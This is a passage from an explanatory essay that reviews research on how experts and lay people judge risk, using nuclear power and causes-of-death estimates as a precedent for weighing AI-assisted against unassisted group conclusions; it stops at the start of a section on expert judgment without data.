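# Expert and lay judgments of risk as a precedent for AI-assisted and unassisted conclusions

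## What is being compared, and why look to research on risk?

Research on risk perception is a branch of psychology that studies how people judge dangers such as nuclear power, pesticides and X-rays. Since the 1970s much of this work has compared specialists with members of the public, because the two groups often disagree about which dangers are worst. Psychologists, engineers and philosophers have argued ever since about whether the public has its facts wrong, cares about something the specialists leave out, or both. Their argument bears on the newer question of how to treat conclusions that people reach with the help of AI systems when other people, thinking without that help, conclude something else.

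### From "better informed" to "correct"

Suppose a country asks two citizens' assemblies whether companies should be able to claim permanent ownership of resources in outer space. The organisers draw both assemblies by lot from the same population and give them the same three weekends. The first assembly has AI advisers that supply facts, summarise the arguments and answer questions. The second relies on what its members already know and tell each other. The first votes in favour by two to one, and the second votes against by the same margin. An AI-assisted conclusion is one that people reach after an AI system has supplied facts, arguments, summaries or advice, so the first assembly's conclusion is AI-assisted and the second's is unassisted.

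It is tempting to reason as follows.

1. The assisted group knew more than the unassisted group.
2. The two groups reached different conclusions.
3. So the unassisted group was mistaken.

Anyone can check step 2 by counting votes. Step 1 is plausible if the advisers were accurate, although experiments on AI advice give some reason to look at what else the advisers changed. Step 3 needs a defence, because it follows from the other two only if we also assume that when two groups differ, the group that knows more is right.

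That premise assumes that the extra information caused the difference, rather than the order in which the advisers raised points or the confidence with which they put them. It also assumes that the information was relevant to the other assembly's reasons for its vote. Suppose the assisted members learned a great deal about the cost of mining asteroids, while the unassisted members voted no because they thought permanent ownership unfair to later generations. The assisted members would know more, but not about the issue that decided the other vote. Finally, the premise assumes that one of the two assemblies was right, when both could be wrong.

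A more careful version of step 3 would be that the unassisted group was probably mistaken, so anyone who sides with that group has to explain why. This version is the one worth arguing about, since hardly anyone would defend a version that allows no exceptions. It is surely sound for plain questions of fact. If both assemblies had to say how many satellites are in orbit and only one had a catalogue, we would use that assembly's answer. Moral and political questions combine such facts with judgments about what matters and how much, and it isn't obvious that a catalogue helps with those judgments.

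### Why the long reflection needs an answer

Step 3 matters a great deal to people who want humanity to think hard, together, before it does anything it cannot undo. The best-known proposal is the "long reflection", defended by the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. The *Long Reflection Reading List* starts newcomers on chapter 7 of Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). *Long reflection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, describes the view that humanity should first reduce existential risk (the danger of extinction or of permanent ruin) to an acceptable level. It should then hold off from ambitious projects until it has worked out what is of value, which on some versions could take tens of thousands of years. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* says that Ord did not mean this as an exact plan. It concedes that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years, but still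 argues for something similar before anyone starts transforming other star systems.

The wiki entry also records a good objection from critics. Getting existential risk close to zero would itself require large, irreversible decisions about space colonisation, global governance and cognitive enhancement, but the reflection was supposed to inform those decisions. If so, they could not be postponed until after the reflection.

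Some writers propose AI help partly because time may be short. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They warn that choices about the rights of digital beings and the allocation of resources in space may arrive too fast for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. They think AI could improve a society's collective reasoning but could also distort it, and they expect a superintelligence that shared human aims to solve some of these problems, though not all. In an interview that Wiblin summarised, MacAskill compared the task to the US Constitutional Convention, which aimed to lock in a process of deliberation and leave the outcome open. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog goes much further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), and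 would hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that revise their own values in light of moral argument, once people have aligned and tested those systems well.

Others doubt that time to think is the limiting factor. *The Long (Self-)Correction* objects that the long reflection suggests humans have merely lacked time to think, when they also lack other things, such as a workable moral framework. On that view, even AI systems that sincerely helped people think, or did the thinking for them, might not be enough.

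Any of these schemes could recreate the situation of the two assemblies on a far larger scale. A group with excellent AI advice could reach a conclusion that a large part of the population, without that advice, rejects. If step 3 is sound, the group can go ahead and treat the resistance as a problem of education. If it isn't, the people resisting might have noticed something the group missed, and the decision may be irreversible.

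### The nuclear dispute

There is a precedent in the United States of the 1970s, when most specialists in nuclear power thought reactors were very safe and a large part of the public did not. Thomas Wellock, a historian at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, described this history at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022). He called the approach of the 1950s and 1960s "trust the experts". The Atomic Energy Commission, which had the awkward job of both promoting reactors and keeping them safe, ran one-way education campaigns about how well the designs contained mishaps. When public hearings became more common, the industry and its political allies welcomed them because they believed more information could only reassure people.

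In the mid-1960s the government's own advisory committee on reactor safety concluded that a core meltdown in the newer, larger plants could release radioactivity past the existing containment. The Commission had to admit that a disaster was possible, however unlikely, and critics made full use of the admission. So from about 1970 the industry and the government switched to an approach Wellock called "trust the numbers", and publicised statistics that put the risk of nuclear power far below that of activities most people accepted, such as flying. The statistics did not win over the public either, and reviewers later found problems in the method behind them.

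Many specialists blamed the public. The psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, who wrote much of the early work in this field, describe in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980) technical experts who questioned the public's rationality and complained of an "emotionalism" that held up progress. *Facts vs. Fears* quotes Pokorny, a public opinion analyst, who wrote in 1977 that the biggest obstacle to a sophisticated judgment on nuclear power was "basic lack of knowledge and facts", and that careful education was the only cure. It also quotes Cohen and Lee, who in 1979 ranked many hazards by how much each shortens the average life and proposed that society's priorities should approximately follow that ranking. They were puzzled that radiation, near the bottom of their list, got so much attention. According to Undark's *To Sway Science Skeptics, First Listen to Them* (2018), which draws on Slovic's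 account, experts called the public's position "irrational", "mistaken" and even "insane".

This is the same three-step inference, with specialists in place of the assisted assembly: the specialists knew more, the public disagreed with them, and so the public was mistaken.

Social scientists now call the thinking behind it the deficit model. Simis and colleagues (2016) define it as the assumption that the public fails to support something in science or technology because of ignorance. On this view, opposition should fade once people are given the knowledge they lack. Critics coined the label, which Nerlich (2017) traces to a 1988 article by Robin Millar and Brian Wynne. They built up the position they meant to attack from a passage in a book on the risks of power production. Pokorny's remarks and the industry's early faith in public hearings come very close to the deficit model, though it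 would be a little unfair to treat it as a doctrine that 1970s engineers held.

Even if people lack knowledge, supplying it might not change their views, because they could hold those views for other reasons. Time's essay *A New Distrust of the Experts* raised the question of whether many citizens felt shut out from power as well as from knowledge, and acknowledged that the public might exaggerate some dangers. A leaflet about reactor containment might correct an exaggeration, but it wouldn't help someone who feels shut out from power.

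The precedent is an imperfect match. Nuclear specialists differed from the public in training, employer and often politics, as well as in information, whereas the two assemblies start out alike. The specialists had also gathered much of their knowledge themselves, while the assisted assembly gets its extra knowledge from a machine. But part of any dispute about risk concerns deaths, which people can sometimes count, so risk is a comparatively favourable case for inferring that the better-informed group is correct. If that inference has problems even there, it will need more support on questions where there is nothing to count.

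### Experts, lay people and expected deaths

In *Risk*, Fischhoff uses "hazard" to mean any activity or technology that produces a risk. He adds that hazards often produce benefits too, which are easy to forget when the discussion is only about deaths.

An expert judgment comes from someone a study treats as a specialist, whether or not anyone has tested their accuracy. A lay judgment comes from someone without professional training in the hazard or question at issue. As Fischhoff points out, even very accomplished scientists are lay people on any part of a risk debate outside their own training. A reactor engineer, for example, is an expert on cooling systems but a lay person on evacuating a town or on the toxicology of pesticides.

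The usual technical measure of risk is expected mortality, the average number of deaths a hazard causes in a year. For a hazard with several possible accidents, an analyst multiplies the yearly probability of each accident by the number of people it would kill, and adds up the results:

expected mortality = p₁n₁ + p₂n₂ + p₃n₃ + …

Take an invented case. One technology kills a single person every day, which makes 365 deaths a year. Another kills nobody in most years but has a 1 in 100 chance, each year, of an accident that kills 36,500 people. Its expected mortality is also 365. By this measure the two are equally risky, and anyone who finds the second one worse is responding to something that the measure averages away. (Lay people, it turned out, do count more than deaths.)

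For common hazards, the technical estimate of risk comes straight from records. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic and colleagues put US road deaths at about 50,000 a year. Reactors had no such record of serious accidents, so analysts estimated the risk from models of how a plant might fail. Because they had to decide which failures to include, their estimate was partly a judgment too.

### Starr's question

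Expected mortality can rank hazards, but it can't show how much risk is too much. Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, took up that problem in 1969. Later writers sum up his question as "How safe is safe enough?" He proposed looking at the risks people had already tolerated. If a society has tolerated a certain number of deaths from cars or aircraft for decades, the accident records may show how much risk it is willing to accept in return for the benefits. Economists call this a revealed preference.

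The paper became famous for two findings, which Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*. The first is that the risk people accept from an activity rises with roughly the third power of its benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be about eight times as deadly and still be acceptable. The second is that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as food preservatives, that bring the same benefit.

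The argument depends on the assumption, stated by Slovic and colleagues, that society has arrived by trial and error at an "essentially optimum" balance between risks and benefits. Without that assumption, the records show only what people endured, perhaps because they had no choice or didn't know about the risks. Starr recognised part of this difficulty in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, and warned that the influence of authorities or dogma could disturb the public's acceptance of involuntary risks.

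Starr's numbers are shaky. In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) tried to reproduce his curves from his data. One source for the third-power rule was miners' pay, which rose with the accident rate. But miners would earn a basic wage even in a safe mine, and when Otway and Cohen subtracted about $2.00 an hour for it, the relationship became close to a straight line. For Starr's other voluntary activities the best-fitting power was 1.8, and for the involuntary ones it was about six, based on only three usable data points. Curves with such different slopes cross, so the ratio between them varies, and voluntary risks can't be 1,000 times more acceptable at every point.

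The benefits were just as uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year by estimating how much national income would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen showed that one could as reasonably start from what the utilities produced and get about $100. If acceptable risk rises with the third power of benefit, a tenfold change in benefit corresponds to a thousandfold change in acceptable risk, as large as the whole gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary activities. Otway and Cohen rejected the precise figure for the gap but did not dismiss the gap entirely. They agreed that control over the outcome and the chance to avoid exposure play an important part in what people accept, and they noted that Starr had hedged his results far more carefully than the people who cited him.

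Starr's approach is nearly the opposite of the deficit model. Pokorny took the public's disagreement with the specialists as a sign of error, while Starr took the public's long-standing behaviour as a sign of what was acceptable. Neither presumption has much argument behind it, and Otway and Cohen raised a problem for Starr's. People made the choices in the accident records on imperfect information and might have chosen differently with better information, but the records can't show what they would have chosen.

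The records also can't show what people thought they were choosing. In 1978, doubts about these assumptions led Fischhoff and colleagues to give people a questionnaire instead of relying on the records.

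## What did the psychometric studies measure, and what did they find?

The psychometric paradigm is a research method in which people rate many hazards on numerical scales and researchers analyse the ratings statistically. It began in 1978 with *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, a questionnaire study by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two co-authors, who took the title from Starr's question. The participants were 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands, all in Oregon.

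### Thirty hazards and a floor of 10

The researchers listed 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, X-rays, bicycles and food colouring. Some participants judged only the benefits of each item, and the others judged only its risks. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study as closely as they could and reproduced much of its wording. The instructions told the risk group to consider "the risk of dying" from each activity and explained whose deaths might count. For electricity, for example, participants were told to think of coal miners as well as people who are electrocuted.

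Participants then put the 30 items in order from least to most risky. They gave the least risky item a 10 and rated the others relative to it, so that a 12 meant 20 per cent riskier and a 200 meant twenty times as risky. There was no upper limit, and the highest average rating in 1978 was 250. Because the ratings are relative, a single rating can't be checked against a death toll, but the order of the ratings and their rough proportions can be compared with the statistics.

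Participants next judged whether each item's present risk was too high, about right or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor. Half of all the judgments were that the item should be safer, 40 per cent were that the risk was acceptable, and 10 per cent were that it could be higher. These results fit poorly with Starr's assumption that society had already settled on roughly the right balance. There was also little relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit. The researchers then divided each risk rating by the factor participants had given, to find the level of risk they would accept. This level rose weakly with perceived benefit, which gives Starr some support. The correlation was .42 in one group and .31 in the other, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

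Finally, everyone rated all 30 items from 1 to 7 on nine qualitative characteristics, meaning features of a hazard other than its death toll:

- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well science knows it
- how far skill or care can prevent death
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once
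- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it "on the level of a gut reaction"
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal, which the researchers called severity

Fairness isn't on this list and appeared only in later, longer ones, so the original study can't support the claim that lay people take fairness into account when they judge risk. Most of the nine items are also at least partly questions of fact. For instance, a person can be wrong about whether reactor accidents kill people in large numbers.

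### Four groups

A year later, *Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) compared lay and expert ratings. The lay groups were League members, college students, and members of the Active Club, a business and professional club. The experts were 15 people who worked on risk assessment. Critics have since questioned whether those 15 people represent experts in general.

League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while the Active Club ranked it 8th and the experts 20th. The experts ranked X-rays 7th, higher than the League (22nd), the students (17th) or the club (24th). Both technologies expose people to radiation, so a general fear of radiation can't explain the lay rankings.

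The experts also thought surgery, swimming and non-nuclear electric power riskier than the lay groups did, and police work and mountain climbing much less risky. All three lay groups agreed that handguns and motorcycles were very dangerous and vaccinations fairly safe, but they disagreed about other risks. Club members saw pesticides and spray cans as much safer than the other two lay groups did, and the students worried more about contraceptives and food preservatives. "The public" in this literature is therefore an average over people who differed from one another.

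To see what the experts were doing differently, the researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths, from records or models, for 25 of the 30 items. They then correlated each group's average risk ratings with these estimates.

| Group | Correlation of rated risk with annual deaths | Share of variation in common (correlation squared) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | .92 | 85% |
| League of Women Voters | .62 | 38% |
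| Active Club | .56 | 31% |
| Students | .50 | 25% |

The expert figure is so high that Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein thought it reasonable to conclude that the experts treated "risk" and "annual fatalities" as the same thing. Deaths clearly influenced lay people's judgments of risk too, but fell well short of fully explaining them.

To test whether lay people's risk ratings differed from experts' because they didn't know the death tolls, the researchers also asked League members and students to estimate how many people each activity kills in an average year. According to a later summary by Slovic and colleagues, lay people can make such estimates, and theirs somewhat resemble the technical ones. But their risk ratings departed from their own estimates as well as from the experts'. Not knowing the death tolls can't fully explain why someone would rate one activity as riskier than another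 while believing that it kills fewer people. This finding is the best evidence in the early studies against the deficit model.

### The same description, a different rating

All four groups then rated the 30 items on the nine characteristics, and their average ratings were quite similar. Both experts and lay people described nuclear power as involuntary, unfamiliar, catastrophic and dreaded, and rated it at or near the undesirable extreme on every characteristic. But the experts' ratings of *risk* were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics, while lay people's risk ratings rose with two of them, dread and severity.

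So the two sides agreed about what nuclear power was like but disagreed about whether those features made it risky. I put more weight on this result than on the rankings, with one reservation. The dread scale was about whether *people* dread a hazard, so an expert could give nuclear power a high score just by knowing how the public felt.

Three of the characteristics, taken alone, had almost no relationship with perceived risk. According to Fox-Glassman and Weber, the 1978 study found correlations of roughly .65 in size for dread and for severity, but only .08 for voluntariness, −.04 for control and .05 for newness. Yet Starr had made voluntariness the centre of his theory, and popular accounts often say that lay people rate a risk higher when they can't control it. Voluntariness and control may still affect how much risk people will accept, which is a separate question.

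Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein went on to see how well they could predict the lay ratings by combining several measures. Their prediction was a weighted sum:

predicted risk = a + b₁(deaths in an average year) + b₂(disaster multiplier) + b₃(dread) + b₄(severity)

The first two measures were people's own estimates. The disaster multiplier is how many times more deaths they expected in an especially bad year. A statistical procedure weighted the four measures so that the predictions came as close as possible to the actual ratings. For League members and students, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was .95, so the four measures accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in ratings between hazards.

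Such a close fit shows that lay ratings were orderly and not just noise. But three of the four factors are beliefs about facts: how many people die in an ordinary year, how many would die in a disastrous one, and how often accidents are fatal. Only dread is clearly an emotional reaction, and people may dread a technology because of what they believe about its accidents. These correlations can't show whether the dread or the beliefs came first.

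### Working through nuclear power

Nuclear power is the standard example of lay people judging risk by more than deaths. League members and students both rated it the riskiest of the 30 items, although both groups also gave it the lowest death toll. League members typically estimated about 20 deaths in an average year and students a little under 30, both below the technical estimate of about 100.

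The disaster multiplier accounts for much of this. For most activities, people expected a bad year to be two or three times as deadly as a normal one, but for nuclear power the multiplier was typically around 100. Multiplying 20 deaths in a normal year by 100 gives about 2,000 in a disastrous one, but individual answers varied enormously. When the researchers did the multiplication for each respondent, almost 40 per cent expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and more than 25 per cent expected 100,000 or more.

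*Rating the Risks* compares these answers with the Reactor Safety Study, a large government assessment from 1975. According to that study, the worst credible accident, in the worst weather and near the densest population, would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. With 100 reactors running, the odds against such an accident in the next year were about 2,000,000 to 1. Multiplying the deaths by the probability gives less than 0.002 expected deaths a year from this type of accident.

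The comparison is somewhat unfair to the public. "Prompt" deaths exclude cancers that appear years later, which many respondents presumably had in mind. Slovic and colleagues also report that the committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study in 1978 was certain the study's margins of error were too narrow, though it couldn't say by how much. Still, a quarter of the respondents gave estimates at least thirty times the official worst case.

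The size of a possible disaster is a question of fact, though a hard one. A League member might expect a reactor accident to kill 100,000 people and rate nuclear power at 250. If she then learned from a trustworthy source that the worst accident would kill 3,000, and her rating fell to 60, most of the original number reflected a belief about accidents. If her rating stayed at 250, she must have been weighing something else, such as who would die or whether they had agreed to the risk. Her answer on the questionnaire would be 250 in either case. The researchers concluded that disaster potential explained "much or all" of the gap between rated risk and annual deaths for nuclear power. They added that it could only partly explain the ratings overall, because disasters play a small role in most of the other activities.

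There is a value judgment here too, because people who agree on every number can still disagree about how much extra weight a large accident deserves. Some analysts had proposed to model the social cost of an accident as

social cost = N^α

where N is the number of deaths and α (alpha) sets that extra weight. If α is 1, a thousand deaths count the same whether they come together or one at a time. If it is 1.2, they count about four times as much when they come together.

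The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor made Slovic and colleagues doubt that any formula based on deaths alone would work. It killed nobody immediately, and they expected few if any later cancers from it, yet it shook the entire American nuclear industry. They proposed that an accident matters partly because of what people learn from it about future trouble. People learn little new about trains from a crash, but a near-meltdown in a technology that nobody fully understands might mean that the safety estimates are wrong. On that account, a strong public reaction to an accident with no deaths could be a sensible response to evidence or an overreaction, depending on how much the accident should have changed the estimates.

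### From nine scales to two factors

The nine characteristics overlap a good deal. When people call a hazard voluntary, they also tend to call it controllable and well known. Factor analysis is a technique for describing such overlap with fewer numbers.

The analysis starts with a table that has one row for each of 30 hazards and nine columns of average ratings. The analyst calculates the correlation between every pair of columns, 36 in all, and then finds the weighted sum of the nine columns that captures as much of the variation between hazards as possible. That sum is the first factor. The second factor is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the first. Each column's correlation with a factor is called its "loading". In the 1978 data, voluntariness had a loading of .89 on the first factor and .03 on the second. Squaring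 these loadings and adding them gives .79, so the two factors together account for 79 per cent of the variation in voluntariness. They account for 80 per cent of the variation in the whole table, 59 per cent from the first factor and 21 per cent from the second.

Researchers have to name the factors themselves, based on the loadings. In 1978 they called the first "technological risk" and the second "severity". Later they preferred the names now in use, unknown risk and dread risk. Unknown risk covers how far people see a hazard as unobservable, new, delayed in effect and poorly understood. Dread risk combines dread, lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and unfair distribution of risks and benefits.

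Those definitions come from later studies with longer lists, including one in 1980 that covered 90 hazards and 18 characteristics. The 1978 loadings are less clear-cut. Control loaded strongly on the first factor (−.83) and hardly at all on the second. Dread loaded .67 on the first and .60 on the second, so it didn't clearly belong to the factor now named after it. The factors can still be useful, but these loadings are a reason not to treat "dread risk" as something the researchers discovered in people's minds in 1978.

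The best-known figure from this work is a map in Slovic's 1987 *Science* article *Perception of Risk*. It plots 81 hazards by their scores on the two factors, with dread risk increasing from left to right and unknown risk from bottom to top. Bicycles and swimming pools, which are familiar and not dreaded, are at the lower left. Handguns are at the lower right because people dread them but understand them fairly well. Microwave ovens, which were still fairly new at the time, are at the upper left. Reactor accidents and radioactive waste score very high on both factors, so they are at the upper right.

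Slovic and colleagues found that the higher a hazard scored on dread risk, the map's horizontal axis, the riskier lay people judged it, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the stricter the regulation they wanted. Expert ratings of risk were much less closely related to a hazard's position on the map.

Other methods produce different maps, however. Most of these studies average across people before looking for factors. Tiemann and Tiemann (1983) analysed individuals instead and found four distinct outlooks. One group saw highly beneficial activities as low in risk and vice versa, while another saw some activities as both risky and highly beneficial. Johnson and Tversky asked people to compare hazards directly, without scales. Participants judged homicide to be similar to war and terrorism, although it is rated very differently on the usual characteristics. Slovic and colleagues, who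 describe both studies, conceded that there was "no universal cognitive map".

### What held up after 35 years

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study in August 2013 with Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. They used the same 30 items and kept the wording as close to the original as they could. After they dropped eight people who clearly weren't reading the instructions, 75 participants remained, of whom only 33 rated risk.

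The order of the ratings had barely changed, with rank correlations between the two studies of .83 for risk and .91 for benefit. Handguns now had the highest average risk rating, at 77, followed by nuclear power at 64. Two factors again summarised the nine characteristics and accounted for 84 per cent of the variation. The variation was split more evenly between them than before, and lack of control now belonged to the dread factor, as it does in the later definition.

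In 1978 nuclear power was an outlier on both factors. By 2013 it had dropped to 10th of the 30 items on unknown risk, but it still had the highest score for dread. People had apparently got used to the technology without becoming any calmer about it, although Fox-Glassman and Weber treat such shifts as rough impressions because the samples were so small.

Several other findings did not replicate. Acceptable risk no longer rose with perceived benefit. Participants also judged only about a quarter of the risks too high, compared with half in 1978, perhaps because many of the activities had become safer. They rated handguns the riskiest, yet on average considered the current level of risk from handguns about acceptable.

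The most troublesome change is in which characteristics predict perceived risk. When Fox-Glassman and Weber put all nine into one equation, dread and severity were no longer significant predictors. Involuntary and new hazards got higher ratings, as the usual account predicts, but so did hazards that people thought were more controllable and better known to those exposed, which is the opposite of what it predicts. I wouldn't read much into the individual results, because the nine characteristics are so correlated, and 30 hazards so few, that small changes in the data can change which characteristics appear to matter. Taken one at a time, dread and severity were still related to perceived risk in the same direction as before.

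The replication is therefore good evidence that lay people rank hazards in a stable order, and that this order correlates with something like dread. It is much weaker evidence about exactly which features people respond to. It included no experts, so it didn't test whether the 1979 contrast between experts and lay people would appear again.

### How Slovic changed his reading

Slovic's interpretation of the data changed more over the years than the data did. He and his colleagues had studied errors of judgment before they studied risk, and *Rating the Risks* begins by warning that if people's perceptions are faulty, efforts to protect them are likely to be misdirected.

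The 1980 manuscript *Facts vs. Fears* opens with nearly the same words, and much of it is about mistakes. One source is the availability heuristic, which means judging an event likely because examples of it come easily to mind. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who defends a plan to bury nuclear waste in a salt bed by listing every way the waste could escape and showing how improbable each one is. The audience may leave more worried than before, because it hadn't realised so many things could go wrong.

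But in the same manuscript, Slovic and colleagues argued that public fears of nuclear power should not be viewed as irrational, because the facts were in dispute and experts had been badly wrong before, as when doctors irradiated enlarged tonsils. They declined to say which side had the more accurate view of the overall risk, and pointed out that the habits of mind that inflate public fears can also blind experts to ways a system might fail. They ended by urging experts to recognise the legitimacy of public concerns and, somewhat condescendingly, lay people to realise "the potential of being educable".

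By the mid-1980s the emphasis had shifted from errors to what people mean by "risk". In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic and colleagues suggested that some conflicts over risk may arise because experts and lay people define the word differently. In the 1987 article, Slovic wrote that there is "wisdom as well as error" in public attitudes and perceptions. Lay people sometimes lack information, he said, but their conception of risk is richer than the experts' and reflects legitimate concerns that expert assessments usually leave out.

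I think the step from calling lay judgments "different" to calling them "richer" and "legitimate" is larger than it looks. The studies show that lay ratings followed things other than annual deaths, and that participants weren't merely ignorant of the death tolls, but not that people *ought* to count those other things, or even that participants thought they ought to. The instructions had mentioned only the risk of dying. A participant who gave nuclear power a high number because she dreaded it may have been widening a question she found too narrow, or she may have been answering the question as it stood and letting dread distort her answer. Slovic's 1987 reading holds only if the first was common. In the second case the same ratings would be errors, and we can check how large they were, at least for hazards whose victims someone has counted.

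## Who was closer to the facts, experts or the public?

A rating of "risk" can mix what people believe about deaths with how they feel about them, so it is a poor test of what they know. Asking only how many people die is a better test. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, did this for 41 causes of death, from botulism to heart disease, and compared the answers with official statistics. Many of the students in the study said that tornadoes kill more Americans than asthma, when asthma killed about 20 times as many. Concerns about control or fairness would not justify that answer, because the question was only about numbers.

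### Botulism, homicide and stroke

In one experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters compared 106 pairs of causes of death, choosing the more common cause in each pair and saying how many times more common it was. In another, 74 students estimated the yearly deaths from each cause. For scale, the researchers told some of them that road accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and told the rest that electrocution killed 1,000.

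These are some results for the students who were given the road-accident figure. The estimates are geometric means, a type of average that a few very large answers can't raise much.

| Cause | Recorded deaths a year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Emphysema | 21,730 | 3,009 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
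| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

The students' estimates rose with the true figures, with a correlation (on logarithmic scales) of .89 in one group and .91 in the other. But the true figures range from one death a year to 1.7 million, so people can get a high correlation just by knowing rough differences, such as that cancer kills more people than lightning does.

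The estimates were wrong in two ways. First, they covered too narrow a range, too high for rare causes of death and too low for common ones. In the road-accident group, estimates went from too high to too low at about 800 deaths a year. Second, causes with similar death tolls got very different estimates. Homicide and emphysema killed roughly the same number of people, but the students thought homicide killed almost three times as many.

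The table shows that homicide, a standard example of an overestimated risk, is overestimated only in relative terms. The students put homicide at less than half its real toll and stroke at about a twentieth of its real toll. Their estimates for the two were therefore nearly equal, although stroke killed about 11 times as many people. In the paired comparisons, only 20 per cent of the students and 23 per cent of the League members knew that strokes kill more people than all accidents combined.

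Lichtenstein and colleagues considered the League members among the best-informed citizens in town. The members chose the right cause in 77 per cent of the pairs, compared with 71 per cent for the students, but the median member's ratios were still off by a factor of about 18.

The researchers warned a new group of students that publicity and vividness distort such judgments and asked them to resist the distortion, but these students did no better than those who got no warning. In a second test, students saw earlier answers that they knew to be badly wrong, along with an explanation of the likely causes, and tried to improve on them. About 54 per cent of their new answers were closer to the truth, compared with 52 per cent for students who had no explanation.

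### Newspapers or acquaintances?

The usual explanation for the second kind of error is the availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This normally works, because common events leave more examples in memory, but it fails when something other than frequency, such as a recent disaster or a frightening film, makes the examples memorable.

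Newspaper coverage may help explain the public's errors about causes of death. Slovic and colleagues describe a count of the deaths reported over a year in two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, but the papers ran about three times as many articles about homicide as about diseases. People's estimates followed the coverage. After the researchers statistically removed the influence of the true death tolls, the partial correlation between estimated and reported deaths was .89 for one paper and .85 for the other. These correlations are very high, but they can't show that the papers caused the errors. Slovic and colleagues point out that public opinion about what matters may also influence what papers print.

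The claim about newspapers became one of the best known in the field, but it has not held up well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, searched for every later study that had collected both death estimates and media coverage for most of the original causes. He found two, one from Germany and one from Switzerland, and analysed them together with the 1978 data. The media overrepresented dramatic deaths in all three countries, but only the 1978 participants overestimated them compared with undramatic ones. The two newer studies provided moderate evidence that people had no such bias.

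The number of cases people knew of among their own family, friends and acquaintances did predict their estimates in all three datasets. People may therefore still judge risks by availability, but using examples from their own lives. This would also fit the table above, since few students have friends who have died of a stroke.

Pachur compared only the order of the causes, so he could have missed distortions in the absolute numbers. He also notes that his result concerns estimates of deaths, and that the media might still affect how risky a technology feels. Even with those limits, his result means that the 1978 correlations are not enough evidence to blame the public's fear of reactors on sensational journalism.

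### Sixty times more deadly

Lay estimates also depend heavily on how the question is phrased. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which one group estimated how many people die for every 100,000 who catch influenza. Their average answer was 393. Another group was told that 80 million Americans catch influenza in a normal year and estimated how many of them die. Their average answer was 4,800, or 6 per 100,000. Both groups were estimating the same death rate, but their answers differed by a factor of more than 60.

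*Judged Lethality* (Fischhoff and MacGregor, 1983) found that people put the illnesses in a similar order whichever of the four versions of the question they answered, and that this order was fairly close to the one in public health statistics. The absolute numbers, however, varied widely between versions. The two standards in the causes-of-death study had a similar but milder effect. Students who started from 50,000 road deaths gave higher estimates for most causes than students who started from 1,000 electrocutions, in some cases five times higher.

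So it makes sense to trust lay people's rankings much more than their numbers, including the estimates from the League members and students who expected a reactor disaster to kill 100,000 people or more. Those estimates came from multiplying two separate answers, and asking directly about the worst accident might have produced very different figures. The respondents were surely more pessimistic than the official study, but it's hard to say by how much.

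### Dose, and the toxicologist's employer

Some lay errors concern how a hazard works. In 1992 Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic compared members of the Society of Toxicology, an American professional body, with members of the public. *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) reports that the toxicologists saw similar risks in chemicals and prescription drugs, while lay people viewed chemicals negatively and drugs positively. Prescription drugs are chemicals, and many are poisonous in large enough amounts.

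The survey also covered dose. Toxicologists first ask how much of a poison someone has taken in, because almost anything is harmless in a small enough amount and dangerous in a large enough one. Lay people paid much less attention to dose and tended to treat any contact with a toxic substance as harmful. This was more defensible for substances that cause cancer, since regulators often assume that no dose is completely safe. But that assumption implies only that a tiny exposure slightly raises the chance of cancer, not that anyone exposed will probably get it.

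The experts were plainly closer to the truth about dose. But the same survey found that the toxicologists were sharply divided over whether animal studies, which provide much of the evidence on chemical safety, can predict a chemical's effect on people. Toxicologists who worked in industry also saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did, a pattern usually called affiliation bias.

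We can't tell from the survey which group was right or where the bias came from. Working for a chemical company might make people less worried about chemicals, or less worried people might be more willing to take the job. But the groups had similar training and still disagreed, so a layperson who wanted to defer to toxicologists on these questions would have had to choose which ones.

### Experts without data

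Where there are no records to consult, experts have to use judgment, and Slovic and colleagues collected evidence that it fails in familiar ways.

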